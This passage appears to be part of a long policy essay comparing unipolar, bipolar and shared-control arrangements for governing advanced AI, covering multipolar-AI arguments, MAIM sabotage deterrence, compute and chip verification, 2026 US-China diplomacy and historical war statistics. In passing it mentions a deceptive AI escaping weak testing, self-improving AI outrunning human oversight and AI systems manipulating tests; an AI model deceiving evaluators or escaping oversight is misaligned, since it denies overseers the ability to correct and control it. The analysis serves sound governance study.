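The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Waltz was mostly counting powerful states, while Deutsch and Singer cared a great deal about how tightly states were aligned. A world could have both two leading powers and loose alliances. Richard Rosecrance proposed something like this in 1966, which he called "bi-multipolarity". The two leading powers would restrain conflicts elsewhere, and the other states would act as buffers between them. Statistical tests have not settled the dispute.

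AI would weaken both arguments somewhat. If machines monitor rivals, a government can follow ten nearly as closely as one, so a two-power world loses part of the advantage Waltz saw in it for avoiding miscalculation. For the same reason, extra rivals would dilute a government's suspicion less. But presidents and ministers, who decide whether to go to war, would still have limited attention.

### Many centres of power in AI

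Some writers on AI have revived the case for having more rivals. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of one organisation controlling the most advanced AI. In Duettmann's view, that much power would attract ruthless people, who would fight for control of it, and attackers would need to break into only one place. The organisation would also probably test its systems less thoroughly than a field of competitors would, making it easier for a deceptive AI to escape notice. Other nuclear powers might attack if they thought someone was about to take over the world. Duettmann works at the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI.

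Duettmann concedes that having many centres of power would bring its own dangers. More people could get hold of tools for biological and cyber attacks, some actors might keep trying to take over, and competition could trap everyone in behaviour that harms them all. She concludes only that the multipolar outcome might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

Her argument only partly supports rival blocs. She favours a wide network of people, institutions and AI agents that check one another, but each bloc could be as centralised as a world government. Competition from other blocs might discourage stagnation, but the struggle for the top job could be as ruthless as under a world government.

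One of her proposals would help even if there were only a few blocs. If AI agents could read one another's code, they could verify how the others would respond before making an agreement, which might ease the commitment problem between states. A government would still need to be sure that its rival was running the code it had inspected, and that officials could not replace that code later.

In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that many centres of power are the likelier outcome. For one AI to win outright, it would have to multiply its capabilities several times before its competitors caught up. A leader six months ahead would be only twice as capable as the next competitor if capabilities doubled every six months, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month. Millidge expected slower growth because training a new model then took three to six months, extra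 computing power brought diminishing returns, and new chips and power stations take time to build. These constraints reflect how companies developed AI at the time, and automated research could change them.

The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power over others before they caught up. Millidge considers cyberattacks on competing laboratories the fastest route, but those laboratories would have strong AI of their own to help defend them. Winning political influence or cornering the market would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. Jialin Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds that competitors need only find a way to resist, which usually takes less time than achieving dominance. Wu gives the example of the atomic bomb, which took from the discovery of fission in 1938 until 1945 to build and even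 then did not give the United States control of the world.

A small lead could still compound over the years. Millidge again responds that the balance of power would check it. In strategy games, a player who pulls ahead of computer opponents usually wins, but human opponents notice the lead and combine against the leader. Millidge expects advanced AI systems to act like the human players. The comparison is suggestive at best, since players can see the board and talk instantly, and they lose nothing real if their coalition goes to war.

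Millidge thinks such a world would be safer because people would get more than one attempt at making AI share human values. If the first powerful system went wrong, developers could learn from it and build better ones. A majority of well-behaved systems could also contain a few dangerous ones, much as societies contain criminals. This works only if attack is not much easier than defence. Millidge also takes seriously the worry that competition would gradually favour systems that care less about people, even if they all started out well.

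### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If Millidge is wrong and one state could pull decisively ahead, its rivals would have to stop it before it did. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how rivals might do this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

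MAIM starts from the fear that one state could monopolize superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might invent new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them, and nobody could hold it to a promise to use the technology peacefully. If it lost control of the AI, the AI might threaten everyone. Either danger would give other powers a strong reason to act while they still could.

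The clearest trigger for sabotage is AI research and development that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves, for example with thousands of them designing their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and humans would have little oversight of the result.

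Rivals would respond in stages, beginning with espionage and warnings, then interfering covertly with the project, and moving on to open cyberattacks if that failed. Physical attacks on data centres would come later, and hostilities against targets unrelated to AI would come last. Escalating gradually would show the other side how seriously its rivals took the matter and give it several chances to back down.

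The threat should deter a bid for dominance because a government that expects to lose its project before completion has less reason to start. Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's leading AI projects very exposed because their data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, many companies have weak security, and states could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Since every leading power is exposed in the same way, each can deter the others.

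MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Its aim is also more limited, as they hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement with proper verification. To make it safer in the meantime, they want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke a response, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid.

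Under MAIM, rival blocs would remain, bound by a single rule against seizing a monopoly on superintelligence. They would enforce the rule on each other, with no higher authority to settle disputes.

### Seeing a bid for dominance in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see one another's progress well enough to enforce such a rule. Computing power, chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but a better algorithm can matter just as much and is hard to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less computing power than they expected. Rivals could just as easily overestimate a threat. If China were stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for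 dominance and attack.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids were rare. Suppose a state makes a bid in 2% of years, and its rival's analysts detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of their alarms would be real. Waiting for better evidence would reduce mistakes but could let a real bid succeed.

It is also hard to say what counts as a bid. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that an intelligence recursion comes too late to be a useful red line, because success might follow before anyone could respond. There is no sharp boundary before it either. Developers can automate their research one task at a time, and a model built for ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too. A model may also improve further after its initial training. Developers often can't predict what a new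 model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less.

Inspections could help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. States would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

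Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but no one has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

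The power grid example supports their argument less than it seems to. Everyone would notice if the grid went down, so the violation would be easy to recognise even if the threshold were vague. But a laboratory could go from using AI as an assistant to letting it run the research with no change visible from outside. A vague threshold can deter a government from going near the line, but it doesn't help the other government detect when the line has been crossed.

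### Whether sabotage would work, and where it could lead

Even a state that correctly identified a bid might be unable to stop it. Abecassis points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if somebody interferes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is spread across many sites and organisations, which would make it harder to damage all at once. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this slowed the projects without halting them.

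Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a government, even if sabotage works. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or presses on and is attacked, so it might as well press on. Iklé saw the same weakness in restorative measures.

How much this matters depends on how reliable sabotage is. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the state, and giving up and being sabotaged are both worth zero. If sabotage works 95% of the time, pressing on is worth 5 on average, and an extra loss of more than about 5.3 from an attack would deter the state. Losing the money already spent might be enough. If sabotage works only half the time, the extra loss would have to exceed 100, so rivals would need to threaten far more than the project itself.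 Abecassis similarly concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the risk of escalation could deter the saboteur rather than the state building the AI. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might then accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. They might also doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that China was only about six months behind, might be able to steal American models, and could probably protect its nuclear forces from an AI-assisted first strike.

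Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even without MAIM, states would fear a rival's superintelligence, misjudge its progress and think about attacking. Agreed stages of escalation and regular talks would at least make the situation less chaotic. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because protecting a project against attack diverts money and effort from research, and a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

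This is a fair defence of discussing red lines in advance, but it doesn't show that states should make sabotage an accepted response. Doing so could itself make attacks more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, because the risk of failure makes a project less attractive whoever the saboteur is. But a victim that can't identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

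Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, assigns rough probabilities to these disagreements, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as predicted.

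The same figures imply a 17% chance that China carries out such attacks and the United States does not back down. That wouldn't always mean a world war, but most of the danger lies there. Sabotage would lead to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which it led to restraint. The estimates are one person's judgement, and the last one is especially uncertain because no nuclear power has ever attacked another's most valuable industry on its own soil.

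### Resilience instead of sabotage

Two of the original RAND critics have since proposed ways to keep rivalry stable without threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay near the front of AI development, and prepare their infrastructure and populations to withstand attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

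Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace rested on second-strike capability, but MAIM would keep each side's AI exposed to attack. Mazarr would instead disperse, conceal and fortify it. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

The two strategies therefore call for opposite policies on security. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might choose not to give American AI the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could see what was happening and sabotage a project without using missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal dangerous models.

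Which strategy is safer depends mainly on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others, so that no single advance would let one country dominate. If he is right, fortified rivals would have time to adjust to each other's gains, and attacking early would be needlessly dangerous. But if recursive self-improvement could produce an overwhelming lead within months, fortified data centres would protect a state trying to take over, and its rivals would have lost their best chance to stop it.

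Abecassis suggests drawing the red line much earlier to reduce the dependence on that forecast. States would limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, both of which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better verification could support earlier limits. Such limits would delay many of the benefits of AI, and governments would have to accept that delay before they had clear evidence of the danger.

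## The case for one regime under shared control and with limited powers

An early limit on chips or computing power would have to bind both blocs. If the United States and China accepted the same limit and the same inspectors, they would already share a small enforcement regime, even if they stayed rivals in everything else. Some people see this kind of sharing as an alternative to both rule by one power and armed rivalry. The major powers would agree on a single set of rules for the few most dangerous activities, enforce them together, and otherwise govern themselves as before.

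Such a regime would be much narrower than the global governance Bostrom describes. It would not stop an ordinary invasion, though it might keep one from escalating into a catastrophic conflict.

### Deudney's theory of mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney sets out the theory behind this view in *Bounding Power* (2007). He calls it republican security theory, after a long tradition of thought about how free cities and federations protected themselves. Writers in that tradition feared both anarchy, which exposes people to attack by their neighbours, and hierarchy, which exposes them to oppression by a ruler nobody can resist. Hobbes's sovereign ends anarchy by creating such a hierarchy. Deudney argues that people are secure only if they avoid both, and that they can do so by setting up institutions whose parts restrain one another. He calls this third kind of order "negarchy".

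How much restraint people need depends on what weapons can do. Deudney thinks that when neighbours can destroy one another quickly, anarchy between them becomes intolerable, and some form of government has to cover the whole area in which they can do so. Nuclear missiles have extended that area to the whole planet, but instead of a world state Deudney favours far-reaching nuclear arms control, in which states bind one another without creating a ruler above them.

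His main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up separate foreign policies and the right to fight one another, but they kept their own militias and most of their own laws, and the federal army was small. Neither level of government could easily overpower the other. The example is only partly encouraging, because the arrangement broke down in a civil war and its founders had much more to build on than the United States and China do. They shared a language and had just won a war on the same side.

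Deudney and Singh applied the theory to superintelligence in 2024. Under the theory, an unrestrained race to build a superintelligence is a severe form of anarchy, and sole control of one by a government or machine is a severe form of hierarchy. The major powers would therefore need to restrain one another before anyone had a superintelligence. If machines do the fighting, a citizen militia is no longer a safeguard, so the restraints have to be built into the machines or the institutions that control them.

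The theory explains the goal more clearly than how to reach it. Some historical evidence suggests that great powers fight less when they coordinate their policies, but accepting foreign inspectors is a much bigger step.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a regime of roughly this kind. The plan began with the Lilienthal report, which Russell admired. David Lilienthal's panel, whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspecting national plants would not be enough. Power stations and bombs could use the same uranium and many of the same facilities, so inspectors would constantly have to guess at a government's intentions.

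The panel proposed international ownership. A new authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, while governments and companies did the safer work under licence. Any government caught running its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but other countries would have plants too, and the seizure would publicly warn them.

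The panel said little about punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

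Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet government refused to give up the veto because it expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in any international body. It also objected that foreign owners and inspectors would interfere with its economy, and their presence would have exposed much of what the country kept secret. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

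The order of steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to build more after disarming. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in 1945, so he might have refused any version. Truman did not want to give up American bombs until he was sure that no other country could build them.

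Removing the veto would have changed less than Baruch hoped, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a major war however the Council voted. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the Lilienthal report, later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to keep the Soviets out.

AI is an easier case in that neither leading power would have to trust a monopolist to disarm, since both already have advanced systems. But private companies own most of what an international authority would have to control, which makes control harder.

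### Watching the computing power

Current proposals keep the Lilienthal panel's idea of a rule that inspectors can apply without guessing at intentions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that bans training any AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. States would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers do more with fewer chips. Each state would enforce these rules at home and let the others check its compliance.

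Barnett focuses on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copies remained.

A government that wanted to cheat could buy smuggled chips, stockpile them before the rules took effect, hide them on a military base or tamper with the monitoring. For now, cheating is easier to detect because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Better algorithms will make it harder to detect by reducing the number of chips a cheat needs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of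 between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the higher rate.

The regime therefore has to limit research as well, which is harder to monitor. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work, and a secret programme would struggle to recruit leading scientists without anyone noticing. But once AI systems could do the research themselves, the programme would no longer need to recruit those scientists.

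*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains more clearly who would judge a violation. In its model agreement, the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold in advance. A jointly controlled technical secretariat compares tamper-evident records with chip inventories and asks for access if something looks wrong. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences.

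The secretariat could report a breach but not punish one. If a small state were responsible, the great powers could apply economic pressure or threaten force. If China or the United States were responsible, only the other would be strong enough to respond, most likely by resuming its own training or by sabotage. The world would then return to rival blocs, though with more warning than it would otherwise have had.

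The two governments would also have to decide how much inspection was enough, and better instruments would not settle that. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects AI to make this tradeoff harder, because software that is better at finding violations in a rival's records will also find more of its secrets. Daley's agreement also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a leader that did would have little reason to sign.

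### Guarantees inside the chips

Some of the checking could happen inside the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies the flexHEG, a security processor sealed in with an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, and in some versions it could block uses that broke agreed rules.

Each side would worry about who had designed the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that two blocs that can't agree on a design use two processors, one from each bloc. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.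 This is the part of the AI proposals closest to Deudney's mutual restraint, because neither bloc has to trust the other or a higher authority.

The devices could also protect the balance of power, perhaps by preventing any member from using more than a fixed share of the world's computing power for AI research, so that a small lead could not grow into an overwhelming one. Aarne and Petrie also consider guarantees of sovereignty, and agreements in which the chips enforce rules that members can update. Changing the rules might require the consent of every designated approver, or of a large majority of members. A baseline set of rules would be permanent, as a kind of bill of rights.

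A cheat could try to corrupt the factory, tamper with finished devices, or build ordinary chips in secret. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc to watch production, and they suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had doctored 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 doctored devices, but only 1% with ten. Random testing is therefore a good defence against illegal training on a large scale but a poor one against theft because, as they note, extracting a powerful model might require only one compromised device. They also rely on several other layers of security, including national intelligence agencies looking for cheats.

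Proposals to enforce rules through AI chips mostly rely on other states to punish violations by retaliating. Chips do have an advantage over inspectors, because a rule built into them can hold without anyone deciding to act. A great power with its own chip factories could still leave the regime, start producing unguarded chips and try to break the guards on the chips it had. This would take time, during which other states could respond. It might take years for a country that depended on foreign factories, and much less for one that didn't.

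### Promises from the leading state

Countries might not agree on a shared regime in time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do if it seemed about to gain a decisive lead and its rivals were thinking of attacking first. They want it to show that it would not use the lead for "trampling", their term for threatening another country's survival.

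They see two reasons why rivals would find this hard to believe, both versions of the commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today might look trivial to a state that had won control of everything. The people in power could also change, or could want different things once nobody could stop them.

Some of the measures they discuss would discourage breaking the promise. For instance, an American president could make it publicly and would lose credibility by going back on it. Other measures would make the promise difficult or impossible to break. These could include AI model specifications that require respect for other countries' sovereignty, hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and legal limits on war powers. They consider ideas such as making the systems degrade automatically more speculative.

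Partial reassurance might be enough to keep a rival from attacking, because the rival can't be sure that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample the rival. If the rival puts the first two chances at 50% each and the third at 40%, it faces a 10% risk of being trampled. If American measures cut the 40% to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5%, and waiting might look much better than war. But a rival that was already certain of the first two would see its risk fall from 40% to 20%, and might attack anyway.

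Only the leading state could break its promise of restraint, and by the time it did, no foreign government could punish it. Enforcement would be left to Congress, the courts and voters. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States came out ahead. Restraint could make dominance by one state less frightening and buy time to negotiate something better, but it doesn't give anyone else a share of control.

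### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing are still far from any of this. Some people have compared the incident channel agreed in September to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Wu.

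The US left export controls on chips out of its proposal for an AI incident alert channel with China, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That probably made agreement easier, but most verification schemes would count chips. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

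China's public position is more favourable to common rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi urged more coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government risks little by favouring rules that the other side is likely to refuse, so Beijing's statements don't show that it would accept inspectors in its data centres.

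The military pledge from that meeting may also be narrower than it first sounded. Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which leaves it unclear whether the pledge covers smaller ones. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in December, their fourth meeting this year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

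People within the AI industry are also pressing for limits. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for action within companies, then among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that worldwide action is the hardest step and may determine whether the others can work, since neither the US nor China will hold back if it thinks the other is racing ahead.

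Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests that the two governments agree to slow or pause specified work when enough warning signs appear, without otherwise limiting the speed of AI development. These signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. The proposal has some of the same difficulties as the red lines in MAIM, but a false alarm would be far less dangerous if it led to a pause than if it led to sabotage.

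In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed American legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. From the other side, a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

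Neither criticism shows that the measures would fail, but American legislation would not bind Chinese companies. A leader less than three months ahead could lose its lead in a single 90-day wait if its rivals kept going. The proposal is easier to defend as a first step towards a shared regime, since a government can hardly offer to let foreigners verify rules it doesn't enforce at home.

### Too weak to enforce, or worth capturing

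Opponents of shared control argue that it has to fail, because a regime that can't compel a great power will be useless when it matters most, and a regime that can will let whoever gains control of it compel everyone. In 1946 the Americans feared the first outcome and the Soviets feared the second.

It is hard to design a council voting rule that blocks abusive punishments without also blocking justified ones. The table shows a hypothetical council of five governments that vote independently. Each has an 80% chance of voting for a justified punishment and a 20% chance of voting for an abusive one, except that a government accused of a violation always votes to protect itself.

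| Votes needed | Justified punishment of an outsider passes | Justified punishment of a member passes | Abusive punishment of an outsider passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 82% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 41% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0% | 0.03% |

Even a compromise of four votes out of five would let a guilty member escape more often than not. Real governments also don't vote independently. If three of the five were close allies, a simple majority rule would put them in charge, and the Soviet Union expected much the same under the Baruch Plan. The voting rule would stop mattering if one member could seize the regime's weapons or rewrite its software.

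The best reply to the risk of capture is to give the regime very little force of its own. Its members would keep their armies, and the shared body would have only inspectors, records and perhaps the keys to some chips. Someone who captured it could steal secrets or issue false reports, which would be serious, but could not use it to conquer anyone. The Lilienthal panel proposed something close to this, relying on scattered plants and early warning instead of an international army.

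Early warning is useful only if states have time to act on it. Suppose a secret AI project needs twelve months to produce a decisive lead, inspectors need three months to find it, and other states need six more to respond. The response would come three months before the project succeeded. If automated research cut the twelve months to six, the response would come three months too late, even if inspectors found the project just as quickly. This strengthens Abecassis's case for setting the limit early.

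A regime like this would be most useful against small states, companies and terrorists, because the great powers could overpower any of them and would often have a common interest in doing so. It would be much weaker against a great power. As long as the great powers kept their nuclear deterrents, the regime could not make them submit, whether it was honest or captured.

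## Have wars been rarer or smaller when power was concentrated?

The case for each arrangement rests mostly on predictions about how states would behave. Past wars can partly test those predictions, because power has been much more concentrated in some periods than in others. Most statistical studies use the Correlates of War, a database that American researchers began building in 1963. It lists the wars between states since 1816 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. It excludes civilian deaths because they are much harder to count.

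### The American wars after 1989

Monteiro used these data to challenge Wohlforth's claim that a world with one great power is peaceful. He counted in great-power years, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
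| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Such wars per 100 calendar years | 25 | 7 | 18 |

Unipolarity looks much the worst by Monteiro's measure, since the only great power spent 59% of its time at war. The last row instead shows his count of wars divided by calendar years. By that measure, the multipolar period had the most wars per year involving a great power, and unipolarity had the second most.

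The share of time at war also depends on whether it is measured in great-power years or calendar years. The 14 great-power years of war under bipolarity could cover as many as 14 of the 44 calendar years, or 32%, twice the figure in the table. They probably did, because the three wars appear to be Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, none of which overlapped. For the multipolar period, the calendar-year share could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%, depending on how often several great powers were fighting in the same year. The calendar-year share matters more for the risk of catastrophe because it measures how often at least one great power is at war, rather than how warlike a typical great power is.

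The 59% figure also depends on when a war is counted as over. American forces fought in Kuwait in 1991, in Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003, so Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of the 13 war years. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, points out that both wars quickly became campaigns against insurgents, fought alongside governments that other countries recognised. If the count for each war stopped at that point, the United States would have been at war with another state in roughly four of the 22 years, or 18%, the same as the multipolar figure.

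Monteiro's explanation of these wars is more useful than his percentages. When there are several great powers, a weak state in a dispute with one of them can seek another's protection, which turns the dispute into a confrontation between great powers. Under unipolarity no such protector exists, so a weak state that defies the strongest one must rely on its own strength.

Wohlforth had expected weak states in that position to side with the unipole. Monteiro replies that for some of them, giving in is worse than resisting. Even a unipole that only wants to keep things as they are can end up fighting them, because they can't be sure it will stay content. Some build up their forces, and others try a small change to see whether it will object. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 can be read as a large version of such a test. A unipole that tries to reshape the world in its own favour, as he thinks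 the United States did in the Middle East between late 2001 and 2005, will meet more resistance. If it withdraws, it avoids these wars, but the stronger states it had kept from fighting may go to war with one another.

In reply, Wohlforth calls unipolarity "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He wrote in 2012 that the world was in its most peaceful period since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, as measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war, the size of armed forces relative to the economy or population, and the chance that a person will die in organised violence. He also doubts that weak states gain much from having a protector. Many scholars think that superpower rivalry made regional wars far deadlier during the Cold War.

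The two men are mostly measuring different things, so both could be right. For example, when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914, Russia came to its defence, and most of Europe was soon at war. When NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 over Kosovo, Russia protested but did not fight. The lack of a protector may have made the 1999 attack more likely, but it also kept the war small.

For catastrophic conflict, the size of wars matters more than their frequency, so Wohlforth has the stronger case. But unipolarity may not be the only reason recent wars have killed fewer people. Monteiro suggests that it may be partly because the United States chose to build an expensive, heavily equipped military that keeps casualties down. Wohlforth also corrects his earlier argument by accepting that being far stronger than everyone else does not by itself let a unipole keep other major powers from fighting. The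 unipole must also choose to provide security in the regions where they might fight.

### Longer records of concentrated power

Twenty-two years of dominance by one country can't show much about unipolarity in general. In *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, Thompson (1986) measured warfare between the leading powers over 490 years, starting in 1494. Such warfare was least likely when one power was dominant or nearly so, slightly more likely when there were two leading powers, and much more likely when there were several. But when he divided the record into shorter periods, warfare was sometimes as likely with two leading powers as with several.

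Thompson was comparing Waltz's theory with George Modelski's theory of long cycles, in which Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States each led the world for a time. Modelski's theory provides several periods of leadership to examine, while Monteiro has only one, but these leaders were much weaker than a state with an AI-backed enforcement regime would be. Monteiro classes the century after 1815 as multipolar, even though Britain had the dominant navy. In Modelski's theory, a leader usually emerges from a great war that has worn out its rivals, so some of the peace that follows may come from exhaustion. In his theory, each lead also erodes and rivalry returns.

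*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) measured the concentration of power separately from the tightness of alliances for the great powers about every five years from 1815 to 1965. It counted power as concentrated when the top two states held more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. Concentrated power and opposed alliances were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

Wayman found that wars were smaller, but not fewer, when power was concentrated. Power was spread out in 34% of the years studied, and only 27% of the wars began in those years. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of the wars that began when power was concentrated. These figures imply that about twice as many large wars began per year when power was spread out.

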